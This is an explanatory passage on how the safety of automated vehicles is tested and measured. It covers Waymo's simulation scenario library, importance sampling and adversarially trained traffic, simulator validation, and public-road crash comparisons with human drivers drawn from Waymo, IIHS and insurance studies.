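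These counts omit minor injuries and many near misses. The OSHA reports cover only severe cases, such as amputations and hospital admissions, and exclude some states. They also do not reliably identify whether a learned component controlled the robot. The evidence on humanoids consists mostly of individual allegations. In November 2025, for example, a former head of product safety at the US maker Figure claimed in a lawsuit that a malfunctioning robot had gashed a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected his allegations.

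The figures are even harder to interpret because no public register records how many hours robots work near people. As an illustration, if 10,000 mobile robots had each worked near people for 4,000 hours a year during the eight years that Sanders and colleagues studied, the 23 accidents would correspond to about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With 100,000 robots, the rate would be ten times lower. Comparing learned robots with conventional ones would require companies to publish operating hours near people, the number of encounters, contacts and emergency stops, and the software version in use.

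## Testing in simulation and on test tracks

In a simulator or on a closed track, engineers can create dangerous situations to see how a new software version behaves before it can hurt anyone on public roads. They can repeat each situation with every version and change one detail at a time. How much they learn about real traffic depends on which situations they choose, how realistically the simulated road users behave and how closely the simulator matches the car.

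### From a crash record to a scored test

Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo tested its software before it carried passengers without a driver in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The tests cover urgent situations that another road user causes, such as a driver running a red light. They leave out broken sensors and similar faults, which Waymo examines separately. The procedure has four steps:

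1. Engineers list the conflicts that could occur within the ODD by combining types of road user, manoeuvres, road layouts and traffic signals. They compare the list with police crash records, videos of human crashes and near misses, and logs from Waymo's own cars.
2. For each conflict, they choose the details that could affect the outcome, such as speeds, timing and parked vehicles that block the view. Recorded traffic supplies realistic ranges.
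3. They turn these into concrete scenarios. Most start as sensor recordings from a test track, where staff act out the conflict at a safe distance or use mannequins. Engineers can then shift the other road user's position or speed in the simulator to make a collision more likely. They create scenarios that are too dangerous or impractical for a track, such as those with light rail trains, entirely in software.
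4. The new software drives through every scenario in the simulator, and the engineers compare its collisions with those of a simulated human driver.

A library of test scenarios made for one city may not suit another. Waymo's cars came across crowds of more than 20 pedestrians 50 times as often in San Francisco as in the Phoenix suburbs where the service had started. The engineers therefore added scenarios in which one person breaks away from a group into the car's path. They also added one in which a person jumps off the back of a double-parked delivery truck. The final set contained over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists.

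### Why nobody can test every combination

A scene in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van might have ten parameters, including the speeds of the automated vehicle and the pedestrian, the size of the van, the light and the wetness of the road. With ten values for each, there are 10 billion combinations. One computer running one test per second would need 317 years to test them all. Ten thousand computers would need about 12 days, but three more parameters would raise this to 32 years. These tests would cover only one type of conflict and one software version.

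Even ten values per parameter may be too few. If engineers vary the moment the pedestrian steps out by half a second at a time, they can miss a collision that happens only if the pedestrian steps out within a particular tenth of a second.

Engineers can instead test just enough combinations to include every pair of values, as SMIRK's developers did. This finds failures that depend on two parameters, but it may miss one that requires a fast pedestrian, low sun and a wet road together.

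Waymo leaves out of its test scenarios details that engineers expect to make no difference. When a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, for example, it hardly matters whether the road has three lanes or five. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing every possible appearance of each object could require hundreds to thousands of times as many scenarios, so Waymo checks separately whether its perception system recognises those variations. Leaving out details saves a great deal of work, but the engineers have to guess correctly which ones are harmless. Even the colour of the overturned truck's roof may have contributed to the crash in Taiwan.

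### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Some of these collisions are unavoidable, so the car's collision count means little without a comparison. Waymo compares its car with NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. The model's response time comes from data on human drivers who were looking at the road, and it is longer when a danger develops gradually than when it appears suddenly.

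A small change in response time can determine whether a collision happens. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 24 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph that can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who responds in 0.9 seconds needs 24.9 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 8 mph, while one who responds in 0.7 seconds needs 22.2 metres and stops in time. Waymo uses a reference driver that responds faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in those with vehicles, but Kusano and colleagues do not give the difference in seconds.

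The simulated driver tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and only the best outcome counts. This gives it an advantage over a real person, who must choose without knowing how each option will end. To pass, Waymo's software must cause no more collisions and no more probable serious injuries than the simulated driver in each of 35 groups of conflicts. It must also do at least as well as the simulated driver across all conflicts with vehicles and, separately, across all those with pedestrians and cyclists.

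Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed but give no collision counts. Readers also can't infer the car's crash rate per mile from the pass, because the engineers mostly left out scenarios that were very easy or impossible for the reference driver and did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes. Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the reference driver, and did better in every case. The reference driver made five collisions less severe and failed to improve one, which implies that it avoided the other ten. The sample is small, however, and the authors worked for Waymo. Kusano and colleagues already cited the 84% figure in 2022, so the comparison is older than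 its publication date and provides little evidence about the current software.

The benchmark can also shift when the software changes. In one group of pedestrian conflicts, a new version braked earlier and harder but had more simulated collisions than the previous one. Relative to the reference driver it had only one more, because the change also affected when that driver began to react. Waymo accepted the new version as more cautious. A reviewer should still check the absolute number of collisions, since a comparison can stay almost the same while both drivers do worse.

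### Estimating rare crashes with fewer runs

To estimate a crash rate, engineers can simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes, but a good car crashes so rarely that they would need an enormous number of runs. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the test and then corrects for this:

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ C(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

p̂ is the estimated crash rate, n is the number of runs, and xᵢ is everything that happens in run i. C is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P is the probability of that run in ordinary traffic, and q is its probability in the test. P/q is the weight of the run, so a crash that the test makes 5,000 times more likely counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

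Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and the automated car crashes in a tenth of those runs and in no others. The crash rate is then 1 in 100,000 runs. Engineers who simulate 10,000 ordinary runs have a 90% chance of seeing no crash at all.

If they instead make the car ahead brake hard in half of the runs, each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 runs they can expect about 50 crashes, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, with a typical error of about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need more than 5 million runs for the same precision.

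The method works only if the test can produce every kind of crash that can happen in ordinary traffic. Suppose a test never includes a lorry losing its load, and it estimates 1 crash per 100,000 runs. If a lorry loses its load in 1 of 100,000 ordinary runs, and the car always crashes when this happens, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. Nothing in the test results would indicate the error.

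Including the event too rarely also makes the estimate unreliable. If a lost load appears in only one in a million test runs, engineers will probably not see it in 1,000 runs. If they do, that single crash has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 100, or 500 times the true rate. Engineers should be suspicious when one or two runs account for most of an estimate.

### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

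Vehicles in real traffic make so many decisions that nobody can list in advance which ones should become more frequent. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to choose them. Ten times a second, a calculation identifies the vehicle that poses the greatest threat to the automated car and the most dangerous manoeuvre it could make, such as cutting in. The network sets the probability that the vehicle makes that manoeuvre. All other vehicles drive as they do in recorded traffic.

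Training such a network is difficult because most moments in the data involve no danger. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and connected the remaining ones. In a related experiment, in which the network only had to cause crashes, they removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to do so, whereas one trained on all the data made no progress.

To estimate the crash rate, they rewarded the network for reducing statistical uncertainty, because a network rewarded only for causing crashes may keep repeating the same one. They also fixed the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre at 1% when collecting training data, because a network that chose its own training data could learn to avoid crashes that were hard to evaluate, and the resulting estimates were too low.

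The table compares the two kinds of traffic on a two-lane highway, where each test covered 400 metres. The third row is the product of the first two.

| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per test, before weighting | 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.21 × 10⁻³ |
| Crashes | about 37 | about 10,100 |
| Tests needed for an estimate within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

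The trained traffic therefore needed about 2,100 times fewer tests. For trips of 25 kilometres, the saving was about 940-fold.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks in Michigan. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with estimates of more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. To keep the number of tests manageable, they used simpler traffic models than in the main experiments. Because the car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, these tests are better evidence of how it plans and moves than of how well it detects other vehicles.

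University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a 99.99% saving in test miles, a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of 1,000. The experiments don't support a single figure, because the factor ranges from about 940 to almost 180,000 depending on the road, the length of the trip and the traffic model.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the trained traffic gives the same average crash rate as their ordinary simulated traffic. The trained traffic produces an estimate faster, but if the ordinary simulated traffic differs from real traffic, both estimates contain the same error. The experiments varied the vehicles' behaviour and the shape of the road, but not the weather.

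### One crash every 240 miles

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source traffic simulator based on this method. Users can add construction zones and dangerous behaviour by drivers, cyclists or pedestrians, each with a trigger and a probability. For example, a driver might fail to react to a much slower vehicle less than 20 metres ahead. The simulator adjusts the probabilities to match real crash statistics.

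From about 6,000 test episodes, Sun and colleagues estimated that Autoware's planner would have 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles. That is roughly 2,000 times the rate they give for an average human driver, which is 1.86 crashes per million miles.

This crash rate was measured in simulation, not on a real car running Autoware. The simulator gave the planner the exact positions of surrounding objects and the state of every traffic light, so the planner never had to deal with a missed pedestrian or a misread signal. With real sensors, the rate could be even higher. The simulated rate also does not apply to robotaxis that run other software, such as Waymo's.

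The comparison with human drivers is uncertain too. Crash records leave out some minor collisions, which a simulator can count, and Sun and colleagues give no margin of error. But these problems are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference. The result is good evidence that this planner handled the simulated traffic badly, but weaker evidence of how often it would crash on a real street.

TeraSim can also reveal faults that a single-event scenario would miss. In one run, a vehicle cut in front of the car, which braked to a stop. The other vehicle drove away, but the car accelerated so slowly that the vehicle behind hit it. Sun and colleagues argue that a quicker restart could have reduced the risk. Waymo's collision count, as Kusano and colleagues describe it, leaves out rear impacts and does not estimate whether hard braking will cause a further crash with another road user. A company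 that relied on that count alone could therefore reward excessive braking.

### Generated camera and lidar data

A simulator must supply sensor data to test perception as well as planning. Recordings are realistic, but they contain only what the sensors captured from the original path. If the new software changes lanes, the simulator needs camera images from a position that was never recorded. Engineers can reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and render these images, but their quality declines as the simulated car moves further from the recorded route.

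Generative simulators create the missing data with a neural network. Wayve's GAIA-2, from 2025, generates matching video for several cameras. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model in February, which produces both camera and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a large, varied collection of videos. In Waymo's demonstration, the simulation starts with data from a real encounter with a wrong-way driver, then switches to generated data as the Waymo car evades the other vehicle.

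The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* explains that further training adapted Genie 3 to Waymo's lidar. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout and other road users' behaviour, and they can change the weather by describing it in words. They can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into data for Waymo's sensors. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the company can now explore situations its fleet has never observed.

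That ability is useful for events such as a wrong-way driver in snow, but nobody can compare such a scene with a recording of the same event. A generated pedestrian might be easier to see than a real one, or the lidar data might lack the false reflections that real snow causes. The car would then pass a test that is easier than real driving. The Decoder notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with its announcement.

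Sun and colleagues found that earlier generative simulators often produced unrealistic behaviour and impossible vehicle movements, especially in longer simulations. Newer models may have improved, but engineers can't confirm this just by checking that the generated video looks convincing. They also have to measure how the driving software responds to it.

### Checking the simulator against the real car

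The basic check on a simulator is to run the same scenario with the same software in the simulator and on a track, then compare when the car detected the hazard, when it braked and whether it hit anything. The simulator's error must be smaller than the effect the company claims. Suppose a car collides in 6% of simulated scenarios and the reference driver in 8%. If the simulator could understate the car's collision rate by three percentage points, the true rate could be 9%, and the company could not claim that its car does better.

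Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at each moment, which usually means it slows down no earlier. These rules are meant to make the simulator overstate risk rather than understate it, but five simulated collisions and five real ones would meet the first rule even if they occurred in ten different scenarios.

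Seventy pairs are also a small sample. Even if the simulation and the track test ended the same way in every pair, the simulator could still be wrong in about 4% of similar scenarios. Across a set of 13,000, that would be about 560 wrong results. For safety, the track tests use only mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists, so they do not check the 52% of scenarios that involve other vehicles.

Computing speed is another source of error. A simulator can wait for each part of the software to finish, so the simulated car might react faster than the real one. Waymo prevents this by adding a delay for each part, equal to the 95th percentile of the time that part takes on the road.

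Results can also vary from run to run. When Waymo repeated the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, a group's collision score changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group in 95% of cases. In a group of 400 scenarios, a difference of six collisions between two software versions could therefore be due to chance.

Engineers can check generated sensor data by recreating a recorded drive in the simulator and running the perception network on both versions. If the network detects 99.0% of pedestrians in the real images and 99.6% in the generated ones, the simulation understates the miss rate by more than half. For unfamiliar conditions, engineers should make this comparison in the nearest real ones. Before trusting results in generated heavy fog, for example, they should check that generated light fog affects the network as much as real light fog does.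 Ullrich and colleagues recommend moving gradually from simulation back to the real world, correcting both the simulator and the driving system along the way.

### How a good score can mislead

Software that has learned to avoid known failures will score well on a library that consists mainly of those failures. Waymo tested its library by simulating what would have happened if test drivers had not taken control. Of 419 simulated collisions in which its car was responding to someone else's mistake, 106 were of kinds missing from the library. Almost half of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios to cover them, but the fact that a first check found a quarter of the collisions missing suggests that more gaps remain.

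Even a complete library of conflicts with other road users would omit some hazards. It would not have included Waymo cars driving onto flooded roads or into closed freeway lanes, because nobody else made a mistake in those events.

Engineers can look for unknown failures with adaptive testing, which uses each result to choose the next scenario. Kusano and colleagues argue that this makes software versions hard to compare, because each version is tested on different scenarios. They use a fixed set of scenarios for comparisons and search for new failures in other ways, such as running new software on recordings of past drives. This division is sensible as long as they add the new failures to the fixed set.

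Simulated road users can make a test too easy or too hard. Feng and colleagues had to replace the standard driver models in their traffic simulator because those models never crash. In a replayed recording, the other vehicles may not react, so if the automated car brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind may drive into it. Engineers can detect such problems by comparing the gaps, speeds and near misses in the simulation with traffic recordings they did not use to build it. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, reviewed 110 studies of rare and dangerous driving situations. They list the behaviour of simulated road users and the gap between simulation and reality among the limitations researchers report.

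Developers can also tune the software to the test, even without meaning to. Kusano and colleagues note that Waymo can use its scenario set to test individual changes during development and to judge the finished version. This helps developers find mistakes early, but the final result is then no longer an independent check.

Suppose developers try 20 versions on 500 scenarios, each version has a true collision rate of 8%, and chance determines which scenarios it fails. The best version will typically collide in about 5.7% of the scenarios, although it is no better than the others and would collide in about 8% of new ones. Developers therefore need a separate set of scenarios that they never see, just as they need unseen images to test a neural network. Shimanuki and colleagues point out that leading companies keep much of their method secret, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a published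 score comes from scenarios the developers had already used.

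## What miles on public roads can show

Outsiders can check a company's crash record more easily than its simulation scores, because NHTSA requires US operators of automated vehicles to report their crashes. Real traffic also contains hazards that nobody thought to simulate. However, serious crashes are so rare that even a large fleet may need years to drive enough miles for a firm conclusion.

### How many miles are enough

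Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, answered this question in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If a fleet has R fatal crashes per mile on average, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − R)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Rn) when R is small. To claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below R, the fleet must drive so far without a fatal crash that a fleet with rate R would manage it only 5% of the time:

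e^(−Rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / R ≈ 3/R

Kalra and Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance, and this would show only that they were no worse than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

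Each fatal crash also raises the number of miles needed. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one fatal crash, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

### Waymo's fatal crashes

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, which it calls rider-only miles. The cars drove these miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

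Waymo cars were involved in two fatal crashes in that time, according to *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a page by a Texas law firm. In January 2025, Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that a speeding car had hit a line of vehicles at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the others. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of an empty Waymo. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its car was yielding to a pedestrian, and that another car hit the rider less than a second later and drove off.

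Kalra and Paddock's rate is the wrong comparison for these two crashes because it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's crash rate is based only on the fleet's own miles, so the human rate must also count every vehicle involved.

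*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides such a figure. On surface streets in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles between 2021 and 2024. At that rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo covered. The table gives the distance a fleet must drive to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

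| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

With two fatal crashes, Waymo was about 14 million miles short at the end of June. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 6% chance of doing this well. Waymo also considers its mileage too low to draw a conclusion about deaths and does not publish a separate comparison for them.

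A third fatal crash followed in Dallas on 7 August. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 mph. Adding this crash to the count would also require adding the miles driven in Dallas, which are not in the 271.3 million.

The early accounts do not blame Waymo for any of the three deaths, although Reyes notes that nobody has formally established the causes. Waymo's count must still include these crashes, because the human rate includes crashes in which someone else hit the driver's car.

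### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so fewer miles are enough to compare injury rates with those of human drivers. The table gives Waymo's results to June 2026. The counts follow from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for crash rates, and do not include uncertainty in the human figures.

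| Crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's researchers calculated the expected numbers from police crash records and traffic mileage in the counties where its cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

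The researchers also corrected the injury benchmark for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police do not hear of 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers divided the recorded number by 0.68. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. The national estimate may not be right for each city, and the intervals do not include this uncertainty. The researchers did not correct the figures for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. If human drivers fail to report some of those crashes, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

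The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, which by Waymo's definition should include the two fatal ones. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report rates it as serious, and lists a crash as "unknown" if it has not yet obtained the report. Reyes found four Waymo incidents between June 2025 and July 2026 labelled "serious" with hospitalisation in the federal data. The police may have rated some of these injuries as less severe. Even if all four belonged in Waymo's count and were missing from it, seven crashes against 58 would still be a reduction of 88%.

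Waymo claims more in its publicity than its data support. Waymo (2026) says that "at least 841 people" avoided injury, but 841 is the central estimate of how many injury crashes its cars avoided. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimate would be about 513.

### The IIHS study

Teoh and his colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They checked Waymo's record by a different method, using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report almost any contact, including minor scrapes that a person would not usually report to the police. After removing duplicates, the researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents and excluded those that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or occurred while a person was driving.

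For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 60% to 75%.

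The result depends heavily on that judgement. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents. Waymo's rate would be 83% higher than the human rate if all 372 counted, and 88% lower if only the 25 clear cases did. The difference would disappear if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 (45%) of the 308 incidents they judged too minor. That is unlikely, because the federal reports mention the police in only 16% of the incidents the researchers dismissed across all companies.

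The study's judgements are independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and crash descriptions. The table compares the study's results with Waymo's own. The middle column is based on the injury counts of Teoh and colleagues, which are small: seven crashes in Phoenix, five in San Francisco and two in Los Angeles.

| Area | IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes |
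|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 82% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 76% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 78% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 3% more | None | 84% fewer |
| All | 68% fewer | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |

The Austin figure is almost meaningless because Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles, when human drivers would have had 1.9. Waymo's true crash rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's own summary, reports the difference as 4%.

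### Why the two sets of figures differ

Most of the gap between 68% and 82% disappears when both comparisons cover only injury crashes. The 68% also includes crashes that only damaged property, and police records of these are unreliable. Waymo (2025) says California's records systematically leave out many of these crashes, and gives this as a reason for no longer showing police-reported crashes on its website.

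The IIHS data support the explanation, although a company has an interest in dropping a less flattering measure. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area and only 29% in Phoenix. This suggests that many minor crashes are missing from the San Francisco records, but Arizona's lower reporting threshold also contributes to the difference. The missing crashes make human drivers look safer and shrink Waymo's advantage to 35%.

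The agreement on injury crashes, 81% and 82%, is partly a coincidence. Waymo counts any reported injury, including a complaint of pain, and finds 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars. Teoh and colleagues count only those that someone would have reported to the police, and find 0.28. The human rates differ just as much. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Part of this difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Most of the rest is probably due to location, because Waymo's figure reflects the city's busy streets and the IIHS figure covers a much larger area that includes Oakland.

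Waymo's version better matches where its cars drive, but it relies on more modelling. A harsher test compares Waymo's broad count of its own injury crashes with the uncorrected human rate from IIHS. On that test, Waymo still has 55% fewer injury crashes overall and 47% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo therefore has an advantage on each of these benchmarks, though its size varies.

### Drunk drivers, old cars and night driving

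Critics object that a benchmark that includes drunk drivers and old cars is too easy to beat. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover.

Insurance claims provide partial evidence of how safe driverless cars are. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of 25.3 million driverless miles, in which other people made nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. That was 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars. Compared only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in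 injury claims against all cars could be as low as about 71%. The study counted liability claims, which provide little information about crashes that other drivers cause.

Neither Waymo nor IIHS could adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data do not include it. About 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If Waymo drives more at night, when crashes are more frequent, the lack of adjustment makes its record look worse than it should. Driving on slower roads may make its record look better than it should. Almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and crashes on slow roads tend to be less severe.

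### Empty cars

A car driven by a person always has someone in it who could be hurt. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars that crashed were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates how much this affects crash severity, using crashes of several companies' driverless cars. Someone was injured in 28% of these crashes, but in 44% of those with a passenger in the automated car. For human drivers, the share was 66%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless cars' crashes and human drivers' crashes.

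As a rough test, suppose every Waymo car had carried a passenger and the company's injury crashes had risen in the same proportion, from 28 to 44. Its 183 injury crashes would become about 285, still 72% fewer than human drivers would be expected to have. Waymo also points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

It is also reasonable to count an empty car as a real benefit, since nobody in it can be hurt. More traffic could reduce that benefit, but at Waymo's injury rate, injuries would increase only if its cars drove more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced.

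### Old software in the average

The 271.3 million miles cover many software versions, some of which are no longer in use. Waymo says that dividing the data by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that researchers also pool versions when they study other safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking.

Outsiders can roughly check how recent software performs by subtracting one update from the next. Waymo's (2026) results for 220 million miles to March 2026 imply three serious crashes and about 155 injury crashes. Subtracting these from the totals to June leaves about 28 injury crashes for April to June, 83% fewer than the roughly 162 expected of human drivers. There were no new serious crashes in those months, compared with eight expected, but some police reports may still have been missing. Recent software therefore seems to do about as well as the long-term average.

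This check cannot isolate a single software version, because Waymo publishes its mileage only by place. The fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week and has about three injury crashes in that time. If a new version doubled that rate across the whole fleet, it would take about two weeks to distinguish the increase from chance. Serious crashes happen only about once every five months, so a version that doubled their number could stay in use for a long time before the increase was detectable.

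### Freeways

Neither comparison covers freeways. Human drivers in the IIHS study areas had 22% of their police-reported crashes on freeways, where higher speeds leave less time to react to a mistake. Waymo's good record on city streets does not show whether its vehicles can recognise a closed freeway lane. Waymo plans to publish separate results once it has driven enough freeway miles.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that joined a freeway and tried to drive around a Waymo. The SUV hit a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo in this account. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison with human drivers because police records do not list untouched vehicles either. The rule applies equally to both, but it would hide harm if automated cars drove in ways that led other drivers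 to hit each other.

### The crashes that remain

Waymo's cars have avoided some types of crash much better than others. The table covers the most common types of injury crash in Waymo's data.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
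| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Follows from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Almost half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in most of these someone else probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but the uncertainty interval for this figure includes no difference.

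In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang finds a similar pattern across all companies. The study used a language model to sort federal crash reports by type, then compared the mix with a national sample of human drivers' crashes. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was less than half as large for automated cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was about a fifth to a half as large. In more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times it was hit from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

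The language model assigned the correct type in only 74% of the cases that Jang could check. It also tended to adopt the companies' descriptions. It recognised only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result.

These rear-end crashes may happen because automated cars brake abruptly and surprise the driver behind. Jang finds no sign of this, since the automated cars were stationary at impact no more often than human-driven cars that were hit from behind. But a car can brake sharply and then stand still before the impact. Researchers would need to know how hard the cars braked in the seconds before each crash to settle the question.

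The evidence on cyclists is less consistent. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes between Waymo cars and cyclists. That rate is 19% higher than for human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's own later data show 86% fewer cyclist crashes with injuries, and three crashes are too few to contradict this. Companies also have to report very minor contacts with cyclists that human drivers would not report.

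### What the record says about a new city

When Waymo enters a new city, an insurer must set a price before the cars have driven there. The insurance paper by Jang proposes a method for this, based on what actuaries call credibility. A city's estimated crash rate is a weighted average of its own record and the average of all cities:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

The weight Z increases with miles driven. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes of all severities from June 2025 to April 2026 and estimated that the cars drove about 116 million miles in that period. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, compared with 5.59 for the four cities together. Because Austin had 7 million miles, its own rate receives a weight of 0.115, which gives an estimate of 6.1 crashes per million miles. Even Phoenix, with 47 million miles, receives a weight of only 0.46.

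A new city has no record of its own, so a neural network compares its streets, population and past crashes with those of the existing cities. Boston, for example, resembles San Francisco. The forecasts are very uncertain:

| City | Forecast, crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |

All three forecasts also look too low, since no existing city had fewer than 2.9 crashes per million miles. San Francisco, on which the Boston forecast mainly relies, had almost 7. The model has a separate factor for each software version, and the forecasts are probably low because they seem to leave out the factor for the version that dominates the data. That factor multiplies the crash rate by about six. With it, Boston's forecast would be about 7.

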